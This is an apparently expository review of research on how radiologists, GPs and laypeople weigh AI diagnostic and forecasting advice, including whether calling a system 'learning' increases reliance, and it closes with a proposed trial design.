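Even when an AI system is static, radiologists both give it too little weight and ignore the overlap between its information and their own. The main evidence comes from an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, revised November 2025). They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone and others with the patient's clinical history, with AI predictions, or with both. For each possible finding, they estimated a probability and recommended for or against treatment or follow-up. The researchers judged the radiologists' answers against the average assessment of five experienced chest radiologists.

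The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that outputs a probability for each finding. Before starting, the radiologists received information about its accuracy and saw 50 example cases. CheXpert's AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates gave an AUC of 0.88.

Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, but less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

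To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used data from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without AI. They fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give too much or too little weight to each source:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{AI likelihood ratio}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's output points towards disease. An ideal Bayesian has $b = d = 1$ and allows for overlap when calculating the ratio. In the best-fitting model, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own reading. With those weights, and leaving out the model's constant term, the doctor in the pneumonia example would move from 30% to about 43% instead of 71%.

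An error of that size may or may not affect the patient. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from radiologists' choices that the median radiologist treated a false positive as half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of one in three. Both 43% and 71% are above that threshold, so either would justify follow-up. But a doctor who started at 15% should reach 50% after a "yes". With the radiologists' weights, that doctor would reach only 26% and would not recommend follow-up. Using the discounted record in the table instead of the full one would not change the decision for the 30% patient.

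In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. The second error helps explain why the AI's advice sometimes did harm. Giving it too little weight does not, since a small step in the right direction is still an improvement. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, and the AI then gives 30%. That may be high for an average patient, so the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease and raises the estimate. But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, and 30% may be low for images that show one, in which case the estimate should go down.

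The researchers calculated that radiologists who ignored overlap would move in the wrong direction in 21.5% of assessments. In those assessments, AI assistance raised the average error by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. It lowered the error by 0.111 in the 24.7% of assessments where the theory predicted a clear benefit, and raised it by 0.033 in the remaining 53.8%. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel.

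This makes it hard to say whether clinicians should rely on AI more. If describing the system as "learning" persuaded radiologists to give its advice more weight, it would reduce their underweighting but could make the double counting worse. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training or longer experience would correct either mistake. Their benchmark was expert opinion rather than confirmed disease, though the results held when they constructed it in several other ways.

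### Advice from an unknown process

Clinicians using an adaptive system may not know how accurate the current version is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), studied a similar problem with 377 US laypeople. Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could revise their estimate. About half had no information about the AI's accuracy. The others knew it was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right for each age group.

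Participants kept their first estimate in 78.6% of 60,252 pairs of estimates. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, well short of the AI's 76.3%. The changes they made did not follow Bayes' rule. When participants had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less and the AI disagreed, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. If the AI's errors were independent of theirs, even someone starting at 10% should have gone only to about 23%. Yet participants who started just below 50% moved up by about eight percentage points, when they should have moved by more than 20.

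Kovach and colleagues found that a much simpler rule fitted the average responses better than a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights, capturing 91% of the predictable variation compared with 42%. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if it is already on the AI's side of 50%, and otherwise move it part of the way towards 50%. However, the adjusted Bayes' rule described some individuals better.

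Kovach and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule gives no single answer for people who don't know how the AI produces its advice. Almost any revision could be rational under some belief about the AI, except a move away from complete certainty. The comparison with Bayes' rule is therefore fairest for the participants who knew the accuracy figures, but they revised their estimates in much the same way as the others. This may be partly because the two groups ended up with similar beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy, averaging 68% and 67%.

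Participants who believed the AI was more accurate gave its advice more weight, but the experiment did not vary that belief independently. Participants also never learned whether the AI had been right, so they had no track record to revise. Kovach and colleagues also re-analysed data from the radiologist experiment and found suggestive signs of the same pattern, with larger changes when confident AI advice contradicted a confident radiologist. If clinicians respond to accuracy figures as the lay participants did, a notice giving an updated system's new overall accuracy may have little effect on how they use its advice.

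## Do people follow advice more when told that the adviser learns?

In several experiments, laypeople trusted or relied on an algorithm more when they saw it improve or heard that it learns. The reason is less clear. A *learning label*, meaning a statement to users that an algorithm learns or improves with experience, could lead people to expect more accurate advice, make them more forgiving of mistakes, or just make the algorithm sound modern. By the Bayesian standard, a label justifies giving the advice more weight only if the advice is more accurate.

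### Why people give up on algorithms

Interest in telling people that an adviser learns grew out of research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs as well or better. The best-known experiments are in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one of them, 361 people at a university laboratory forecast how well business students had done on their course. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result each time. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts for the next 10 students or on their own.

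In all four studies that varied whether participants saw the model's forecasts, those who had seen them were less likely to choose the model, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters every time. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the business students, and 90–97% larger in another task about airline passengers. Seeing a person's mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to choose that person.

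Dietvorst and colleagues trace one possible explanation to a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who suggested that people reject algorithms because algorithms cannot learn. Their participants thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That was reasonable, since the model was a fixed formula built from past data, but it still forecast more accurately than people did.

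An inability to learn is only one suspected cause of the aversion to algorithms. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* also lists the beliefs that algorithms should be nearly perfect and that they overlook unusual circumstances. Telling doctors that an AI learns does little to address the concern about unusual circumstances, which a doctor might well raise about a patient with scarred lungs.

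*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people followed an algorithm's financial advice more closely than identical advice from a crowd. Researchers call this preference for algorithmic advice *algorithm appreciation*, and it seems to be more common when people have not yet seen the algorithm make mistakes.

### Watching an adviser improve

Berger and colleagues tested whether visible improvement could prevent the loss of reliance. Their participants were 452 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers imagined managing a call centre and predicted the number of calls on a given day from information such as recent sales. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth prediction that determined their bonus. The researchers calculated the weight of advice from that round.

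Some workers did not see the adviser's predictions until the ninth round. The others saw one in every practice round, followed by the true number of calls. One version of the adviser stayed at roughly the same accuracy, with an average error of 5.5%. The other improved, with an error of 12.0% in the first round and 4.5% in the eighth. The researchers called the adviser either "Prediction Software" or an "Industry Expert", and told nobody that it learned. The average weights of advice were as follows:

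| What participants saw in practice | Software | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Advice that did not improve | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Advice that improved | 63.6% | 54.9% |

Participants gave the improving software 24 percentage points more weight than the software that did not improve. If the emergency doctor weighted advice the same way, a first estimate of 30% and advice of 80% would lead to a final estimate of 62% with the improving software and 50% with the other. But the improving software got less weight than software whose mistakes people had never seen.

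The 24-point difference is statistically significant but imprecise. Berger and colleagues left weights below 0 and above 1 unchanged, and their standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.7. A standard deviation that large would be impossible if every weight lay between 0 and 1, so some responses must have been extreme, and a few of them could have shifted the averages considerably.

The higher weight, which people gave to the improving software, was probably closer to the right one. In a pretest, people's own predictions were off by 5.5% on average. If their errors were independent of the adviser's, the best weight to give the advice would be 50% for an equally accurate adviser and about 60% for one with an error of 4.5%. By that rough standard, people gave too little weight to the software that did not improve and about the right weight to the software that did.

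### Reading that an algorithm learns

Most users of a diagnostic system are more likely to read about its improvement than to see it case by case, with the right answer after each one. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested written descriptions in seven preregistered studies with 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers. The first two studies confirmed that people consider algorithms less able to learn than humans. When the task was recommending a treatment for a disease, participants rated humans' capacity to learn at 5.78 out of 7 and algorithms' at 4.60.

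The other five studies compared algorithms with and without signs of learning. Some participants read a record of improvement, such as 60% correct in the first three months, 70% in the first six and 80% in the first year. Others read only the final figure. Two of the studies used the name "machine learning algorithm", and one of these also included an explanation that the algorithm learns more with each mistake.

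| Task | Sign of learning | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing personality | Record rising to 80% correct | Trust (1–7) | 4.48 | 5.00 |
| Assessing personality | Record rising to 80% correct | Chose algorithm over psychologist | 50.5% | 66.3% |
| Matching dating partners | Record rising to 85% good matches | Trust (1–7) | 4.47 | 4.99 |
| Matching dating partners | Name and explanation | Trust (1–7) | 4.47 | 5.05 |
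| Estimating the quality of art | Name only | Chose algorithm over own judgement | 43.6% | 66.7% |
| Selecting art | Record rising to 65% of works sold | Preference for algorithm (0–100) | 41.0 | 47.7 |

All six differences are statistically significant and favour the learning algorithm. None of them measures weight of advice, however, because participants rated or chose an algorithm without revising their own judgement after receiving its advice. Most of the tasks also concerned taste or personality, where Reich and colleagues expected distrust of algorithms to be greatest and improvement therefore easiest to detect.

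*Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacon and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of a learning label. In its five studies, 1,167 participants with a financial incentive made a decision about either finance or healthcare. They used algorithms more when these were labeled as "learning" than when they had no such label. Once accuracy passed a threshold, this gap widened as the advice became more accurate.

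This is useful support because the studies covered whether people took up advice as well as which adviser they chose, and some concerned health. But the abstract gives no effect sizes, and it contains no information on whether participants also saw the algorithm improve or whether labelled and unlabelled advice were equally accurate in every comparison. It is better evidence that a label increases use than of the size of the increase.

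### Do people simply expect better advice?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on a system if they had heard or seen that it was more accurate. When Reich and colleagues asked participants to choose between a psychologist and an algorithm they knew nothing about, 26.7% chose the algorithm. Adding that it was right 80% of the time raised this to 50.5%, a larger gain than the further 16 points from a record of improvement. If people take "learning" to mean "accurate", telling them that an adviser learns could increase their reliance on it much as an accuracy figure does.

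Both teams tried to rule this out by matching the algorithms' accuracy, but they could match only past accuracy. In the call-centre experiment, the improving adviser had the larger average error across the practice rounds (6.3% against 5.5%), and the two advisers were equally accurate in the eighth round. But the improving adviser's errors in rounds five to seven were 5.1%, 4.8% and 4.6%, while the other's were mostly above 5%. Anyone who went by recent rounds, or expected the trend to continue, had good reason to expect better advice from the improving adviser in the ninth round. The paper's main text does not report whether the two advisers were equally accurate in that round.

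A bigger problem is that Reich and colleagues' accuracy figures are cumulative if read literally. "First 6 months: 70% correct" includes the first three months, when the figure was 60%. If the algorithm assessed the same number of people each month, it was right 80% of the time in months four to six. By the same reasoning, 80% for the whole first year means 90% in its second half. Participants who read the record this way were comparing an algorithm that was currently right 90% of the time with one that was right 80% of the time. In the dating study, the equivalent figures are 95% and 85%.

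The study on selecting art avoids this ambiguity. Of the works the improving algorithm selected, 55% had sold two years earlier, 60% the year after and 65% so far in the current year, while the other algorithm's selections had sold at a rate of 65% over two years. The improving algorithm had the worse overall record, yet people liked it slightly more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But participants could reasonably have expected 70% of its selections to sell the following year.

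Expected accuracy alone explains the results for human advisers less well. Participants trusted a psychologist about equally whether the psychologist's record was improving (4.97) or not (4.96). In the call-centre experiment, participants gave slightly less weight to the human expert who improved than to the one who did not, even though the predictions were the same as the software's. If people had simply projected the trend forward, they should have given more weight to improving human advisers too. They probably did not because people already assume humans learn, so evidence of learning changes their minds only about algorithms. That change could still include expecting better advice from the algorithm in future.

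To test whether expected accuracy explains the label's effect, researchers could tell all participants that both systems are 85% accurate on the cases at hand and that the learning system will not change until the study is over. If participants believed this and the label still increased reliance, expected accuracy would not be the explanation.

Another useful test would vary what people are told while keeping what they see the same. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close. Participants gave feedback on a system that classified images by whether they contained a human face. The researchers told some participants that the system would update from their feedback between rounds, and told others that the feedback was for quality control. This comparison is complicated because people may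 view a system more favorably if they believe they are teaching it, whether or not they expect it to become more accurate. The researchers also reused data from an earlier study for two of the four conditions, so they did not assign participants to all four at random.

### Are people more forgiving of a learner?

Telling doctors that a system learns might also change how they interpret its mistakes. A doctor who sees a fixed pneumonia detector miss an obvious case may assume that it will miss the next one like it. A doctor who has been told that the detector learns may hope that it has already corrected the fault. If so, the label should affect reliance most after doctors have seen errors, and have little effect when they have never used the system.

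The call-centre results fit this account. People gave the software's advice about 35 percentage points less weight when they saw it err without improving, but only 11 points less when they saw it err and improve. However, every participant who saw improvement also saw the errors become smaller, so the experiment can't show whether people forgave the early errors or simply noticed that the later advice was more accurate.

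Forgiveness cannot explain the whole effect. In the study on estimating the quality of art, calling the algorithm a "machine learning algorithm" raised the share of participants who chose it by 23 percentage points, even though they had no information about its past performance and so knew of no mistakes to forgive. A clearer test would show people the same errors from the same system but tell only half of them that it learns, then repeat this with a system that had made no errors. If the label works by making people more forgiving, it should make more difference when the system has made errors.

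People may also not punish algorithms for errors as consistently as the theory requires. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked 100 people in the UK to forecast river levels for a flood protection organisation and analysed the answers of 87. All participants saw the same advice, but half thought it came from an algorithm and half from an expert. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their initial tokens, which counted towards their pay. The advice in the other nine rounds was good.

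After the bad advice, reliance on the algorithm did not fall any more than reliance on the expert. The estimated difference in the change in weight was 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.26 to 0.28. Because the sample was small, reliance on the algorithm could still have fallen considerably more than reliance on the expert, by an amount similar to some of the differences in the call-centre experiment. Participants could also see the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, which may have persuaded them that the first mistake was unusual.

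Over the later rounds, the weight people gave the algorithm rose by 0.28 more than the weight they gave the expert. This evidence is weak because the difference reached conventional significance only after Leffrang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial expectations. But it suggests that a run of good advice can restore reliance on an algorithm without any mention of learning. Some participants may also have seen one bad forecast followed by nine good ones and concluded that the algorithm had learned.

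The theory behind the forgiveness account comes partly from research on people. Reich and colleagues built on *The (bounded) benefits of correction*, a 2018 paper by Kupor and colleagues, which found that observers think well of people who make a mistake and correct it. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists a failed replication of that paper from 2026, although the averages still differed in the original direction. The failed replication weakens the analogy between human and algorithmic learners, but it did not involve algorithms, so it does not weaken the results about them.

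### Does "machine learning" just sound better?

Reich and colleagues recognised a weakness in the dating study. It compared a "machine learning algorithm" with a "traditional analytical algorithm", and people may have trusted the second less because the word "traditional" made it seem outdated. The study on estimating the quality of art called the alternative simply an "algorithm", and the gap in trust remained.

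But "machine learning" has other appealing associations besides learning. In a short piece on a year of social media posts, Chacon compared the shares of positive and negative mentions of different terms. The positive share exceeded the negative share by 54 percentage points for "machine learning", 42 for "artificial intelligence" and 15 for "algorithm". Chacon attributes the difference to the first two terms sounding more human-like. Social media posts are a poor guide to how a label affects people in an experiment, but the figures show that replacing "algorithm" with "machine learning algorithm" can change more than whether people think the adviser learns.

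A newer or more fashionable name doesn't always help. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies in which people preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot". This result makes novelty alone an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from sounding modern, because people may associate chatbots with casual conversation or poor customer service.

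In *Preventing algorithm aversion*, the effect of the label "learning algorithm" grew once the advice was good enough. The label may have led people to interpret good advice as a sign of progress, whereas a name that was merely attractive might be expected to increase use at every level of accuracy. But people may also reject poor advice whatever its label, which would leave little room for any name to help. A researcher could compare "learning algorithm" with an equally appealing name that does not imply learning, such as "advanced algorithm", while keeping the advice the same. Reich and colleagues leave open whether "learning algorithm" would work as well as the more familiar "machine learning algorithm".

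Reich and colleagues recommend that companies put "machine learning" in their products' names because, they say, nearly all algorithms on the market are constantly updating. Most marketed medical AI is not, so putting "machine learning" in the name of a frozen pneumonia detector could mislead doctors into thinking it still learns, even though the term is accurate.

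## Do clinicians treat learning systems differently from fixed ones?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to be told that their diagnostic AI was adaptive or static. Experiments have tested the effect of describing an AI as learning on laypeople, but predictions about clinicians have to rest on experiments that changed something else about the AI.

The closest test is a field experiment on a large Chinese platform for online consultations, reported in *Physician Adoption of AI Assistant* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024). The platform gave 583 physicians an assistant that suggested what to ask each new patient. For about half of them, a machine learning algorithm built from past consultations tailored the questions to the patient's complaint. The others got the same standard paragraph every time, which asked about onset, symptoms and possible triggers. The day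 before the launch, the platform announced the feature to about half of each group, describing the suggestions either as "generated by the machine learning algorithm" or as "automated and fixed". The rest got no announcement. The table gives the share of physicians who used a suggestion at least once in two weeks.

| | Fixed assistant | Machine-learning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 27.3% | 86.8% |
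| Announcement | 66.7% | 88.4% |

The tailored questions were far more popular even with physicians who had read no description, so most of that gap must come from the content. Announcing the fixed assistant raised its use by 39 percentage points, compared with less than two for the machine-learning one. The announcements therefore narrowed the gap between the assistants from 60 points to 22, when they should have widened it if the words "machine learning" had attracted physicians and "fixed" had put them off.

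This is weak evidence against a learning label, though. Even without an announcement, nearly nine in ten physicians used the machine-learning assistant, so use could not increase much. Physicians also read in the announcements that the suggestions came from the platform, and Hou and colleagues think this made the standard paragraph more credible. Neither announcement included the fact that the assistant would keep learning. Trying a suggested opening question once also carries little risk compared with accepting a suggested diagnosis, which can harm a patient.

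### Advice with an AI label

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians respond differently to the same advice depending on its stated source. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case description and diagnostic advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

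The radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The label affected their ratings about half as much as whether the advice was right or wrong, but it did not significantly affect their diagnoses. Among the other physicians, the label did not significantly affect ratings or diagnoses, although a small effect on diagnoses remains possible (p = 0.081). Labelling a system as one that learns could have the same limited effect.

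Wrong advice affected diagnoses much more than the label did. Among the physicians in internal and emergency medicine, 42% misdiagnosed every patient for whom they got wrong advice, as did 28% of the radiologists. Gaube and colleagues did not record diagnoses before giving the advice, so they could not rule out that some physicians would have misdiagnosed those patients anyway.

The label on a result changed doctors' behaviour in an experiment that compared an AI tool with a test they knew well. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, presented 372 Danish GPs with hypothetical patients who had symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The GPs estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. Some were told that the result came from an AI tool, and others that it came from a urine dipstick. Both groups were given the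 same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (60%), but the AI group changed their estimates 41% less.

About a third of the GPs hardly responded to the AI. If everyone in the dipstick group used the dipstick result, these GPs would account for most of the difference, and the GPs who used the AI would have moved only about 12% less than the dipstick group.

The GPs who used the AI also gave its negative results too little weight. With these accuracy figures, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise the estimate to 67%, but a negative one should lower it to 25%. The GPs allowed for this with the dipstick but not enough with the AI, so they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

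Huang and colleagues kept the stated accuracy the same, but GPs have had years to get used to dipsticks, so the result can't separate distrust of AI from distrust of anything new. Either would matter for an adaptive system, which may never become as familiar as a dipstick if it keeps changing. The reasons GPs gave also suggest that describing a tool as learning from new cases could divide them by strengthening the views they already hold. Those who used the AI were more likely to recognise that it drew on more data than they had, while those who ignored it were more likely to be sceptical of it and to object to its opacity.

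### Stated accuracy

If a learning label works by making people expect more accurate advice, a direct statement about accuracy should work at least as well. Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues (2026), in *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account*, tested such statements on 83 doctors training in general practice. The residents classified 50 skin lesions as malignant or benign, saw a suggestion for each, and could then change their answer. For one block of images, they read that the AI tool was more accurate, and for the other that it was less accurate, but the suggestions were equally accurate in both.

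The description had no significant effect on how much the residents relied on the AI (p = 0.319) or on how many lesions they classified correctly (p = 0.923). It did affect their confidence, which rose on a 1-to-10 scale from 6.81 without AI to 7.05 with the supposedly better tool. The rise to 6.89 with the supposedly worse tool was not significant.

These residents used both tools and had been told outright which was better, so a vaguer hint that a tool learns would probably have changed their answers even less. With 83 participants, the study could still have missed a small effect. The residents could also see the images, and their odds of switching to the AI's answer were about twice as high when it was correct. Higher confidence can do harm even when the diagnosis stays the same, since a doctor who feels surer that a mole is benign may be less inclined to ask a dermatologist.

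### Explanations

An explanation gives a clinician more to evaluate than a label does. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in China to choose among five drugs for each of 15 patients. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, and could then change their answer. About half of them also read the model's reasoning. The cases came from a question bank on which GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time.

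Khanna and colleagues used Bayes' rule in reverse to work out how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. Suppose a student gives a drug probability $p$ before the AI recommends it and $\pi$ afterwards. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, the accuracy $\mu$ that would justify this change satisfies

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{4\mu}{1-\mu}$$

A student who goes from 30% to 85% is treating the AI as about 77% accurate. The AI is actually 73% accurate, so the student should have stopped at about 82%.

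When the recommendation was correct and came with an explanation, the students on average treated the AI as 88.2% accurate, 15.2 percentage points above its actual accuracy. The explanation accounted for only 4.3 of those points, since students who saw no explanation treated the AI as 83.9% accurate when its recommendation was correct. When the recommendation was wrong, students treated the AI as 75.8% accurate without an explanation and 79.2% accurate with one.

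Some of the students' excess reliance on correct recommendations may have been reasonable. The formula assumes that the recommendation is the only new information, but seeing the right drug named may remind a student why it is right. That reason doesn't apply to the wrong recommendations, which the students also followed too readily.

Explanations helped students when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong. They raised the average probability students assigned to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI recommended it, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI recommended another. The harm was greatest for students whose first choice had been correct. After a wrong recommendation, these students assigned the correct drug a probability of 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one.

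A learning label could do similar harm, perhaps with less benefit, because it is the same for every patient and doesn't indicate which recommendations are wrong. An explanation differs from case to case, so a clinician might catch a mistake in it. If the label makes clinicians more willing to accept advice, they will probably accept more bad advice too.

### Physicians and laypeople in the same study

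In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that physicians resisted wrong AI advice much better than laypeople did. They asked 623 laypeople to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice lowered the laypeople's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when the AI gave only a prediction, and by 21.1 points when a language model also explained the prediction. It hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation.

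Xu, quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while laypeople may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. If so, labeling an AI as a learning system should matter less to clinicians, because their training gives them a better way to judge its advice.

But the physicians would have made few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to change. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. They saw wrong advice in a total of roughly 380 cases, and at that rate they would have been right in about 44 of them. Their accuracy would also have stayed the same if they had switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis, though the switch might change a patient's treatment.

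To allow for the difference in tasks, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were correct only when the AI was. But this measure partly reflects skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both of two cases with wrong advice, and so could look deferential. The comparison suggests that training helps people resist bad advice, but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

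The order mattered for physicians too. More of them met the definition of deferential when they saw the AI's prediction before they had a diagnosis of their own to check it against. The increase was largest (19 percentage points) with the language model's explanations.

### Why clinicians might react differently to a learning label

More experienced clinicians seem to rely more on their own judgement. Among the 28 pathology experts who estimated tumour cells, Rosbach and colleagues found that those with more experience, and those with more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Küper and colleagues found that their dermatologists kept more of their correct answers and accepted less of the correct advice than a general audience who had classified paintings by period. The researchers suggest that this may reflect the dermatologists' expertise and the greater risks of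 medical decisions, but the comparison is only suggestive because classifying paintings is so different from diagnosing skin cancer.

In a survey of 65 radiologists, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 33 said they trusted the tool's output when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Labeling an AI as a learning system can change a diagnosis only when the AI disagrees with the clinician, so the label would have to overcome considerable resistance.

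Expertise might reverse the lay result. An emergency doctor who knows that retraining can make a model worse at their hospital may take "adaptive" as a warning that the version they tested has changed. A learning label could still help after a visible error. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, some studies found that clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. Nobody seems to have tested whether a learning label would reduce that loss of trust.

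Liability is another reason for caution, one that participants in online experiments didn't have. In *Referring Physicians Prioritise Transparent AI in Radiology*, a quarter of respondents chose responsibility and liability as their main concern about trusting AI. Suppose a patient sues the emergency doctor over a missed pneumonia. If the doctor followed a static system, experts can run the same model on the same X-ray, but with an adaptive system they can do so only if the maker kept the old version. That might make doctors more reluctant to follow an adaptive system. But a doctor may also find it awkward to explain overruling a system that its maker advertised as constantly improving.

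*How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence*, a trial registered with ISRCTN, compares doctors' accuracy and confidence under full, shared and "dynamic" responsibility and in a control condition. It may show how much responsibility matters in general. It tests rules about responsibility rather than descriptions of the AI, but a similar trial could test both together.

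The effect of a label may also depend on how difficult the case is. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a re-analysis of mammogram readings by 50 professionals, with and without computer-aided detection. The software raised the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. It lowered the six most skilled readers' detection rate for difficult cancers by 14.5 points, although with so few readers the true figure could be from about 3 to 26. In the chest X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues found that physicians were much more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice in cases where the disease was somewhere readers often overlook, such as behind the heart.

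Labelling an AI system as one that learns should make no difference on obvious cases, where doctors don't need its advice. On difficult cases, the label might lead an emergency doctor to accept a correct diagnosis of a faint pneumonia, but lead a chest specialist to give up a correct reading. The label's average effect on accuracy across all doctors and cases could then be close to zero even if it had changed many diagnoses.

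### A trial that would answer the question

Researchers could separate the effect of the description from that of the system's behaviour by varying both. Each of four groups of doctors would read that the pneumonia detector is either adaptive or static, then use a version whose accuracy either improves or stays the same.

In the call-centre experiment, the improving software gave different advice from the constant software, and may have been more accurate by the end. A trial with doctors could avoid this problem by giving everyone the same cases and advice, but in an order that differs between groups. Suppose all the doctors see 40 practice X-rays, with wrong advice on 10 of them, and learn the true diagnosis after each. With the constant version, five of the errors come in each half. With the improving version, eight come in the first half and two in the second, so its accuracy rises from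 60% to 90%. The system could believably be described as static or as learning with either order, since a static system can make most of its mistakes early by chance. All the doctors then see the same 24 test X-rays with the same advice, but aren't told the diagnoses.

If the description alone affects doctors, those who read "adaptive" will follow the advice more often even when accuracy stays constant. If doctors respond to the improvement they see, they will follow the improving version more often under both descriptions. They may also follow the advice more often only when the system is both described as adaptive and improving, because doctors who think it is static might dismiss its recent success as luck.

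Before the test X-rays, the researchers should ask the doctors how accurate they expect the advice to be, to check whether expected accuracy explains any difference. They should also ask whether the doctors noticed an improvement, because doctors don't always learn from outcomes. DHInsights reports a July 2026 study in which doctors were still inclined to trust an AI after seeing results that contradicted it.

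The doctors would record a first diagnosis for each test X-ray before seeing the advice, so that the researchers could calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for each group. A label that raised relative AI reliance would be useful if relative self-reliance stayed the same. If relative self-reliance fell, the label might do more harm than good, depending on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

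*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) offers a precedent for parts of this design. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to one of three types of AI advice and did not tell them about the other types. They withheld the advice on one randomly selected case to see what clinicians did without it, and they analysed good and poor advice separately. Hiding the other versions would be especially important in a trial of labels, because a doctor who knew that colleagues were reading a different description could easily guess the trial's purpose.

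The number of doctors the trial needs would depend on how often a doctor who was right to begin with receives wrong advice, because wrong advice is informative only in those cases. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists gave up 14.4% of their correct answers after wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, a trial would need about 700 such cases under each description. The dermatologists produced about 2.5 each. At that rate, the trial would need some 550 doctors, and more if each doctor tends to respond in the same way every time. Detecting an equally large difference between the label's effects on the improving and constant versions would take about four times as many doctors. Including more wrong advice would reduce the number of doctors needed, but it would make the AI less accurate than any that a hospital would want to buy.

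### Effects that develop with use

A single session can't show how doctors will respond to a description after months of use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over repeated use (*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, 2026). They recommend estimating four effects at each point in a trial.

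Suppose that, in the tenth week of a trial, doctors who have never had the AI diagnose 70% of patients correctly. Doctors who first get it that week diagnose 78% correctly, and those who have had it from the start diagnose 75% correctly. Doctors who had it until that week diagnose 67% correctly.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Global | AI from the start, against never | 75 − 70 = +5 |
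| Immediate | AI for the first time, against never | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation | AI from the start, against AI for the first time | 75 − 78 = −3 |
| Skilling | AI until now but not today, against never | 67 − 70 = −3 |

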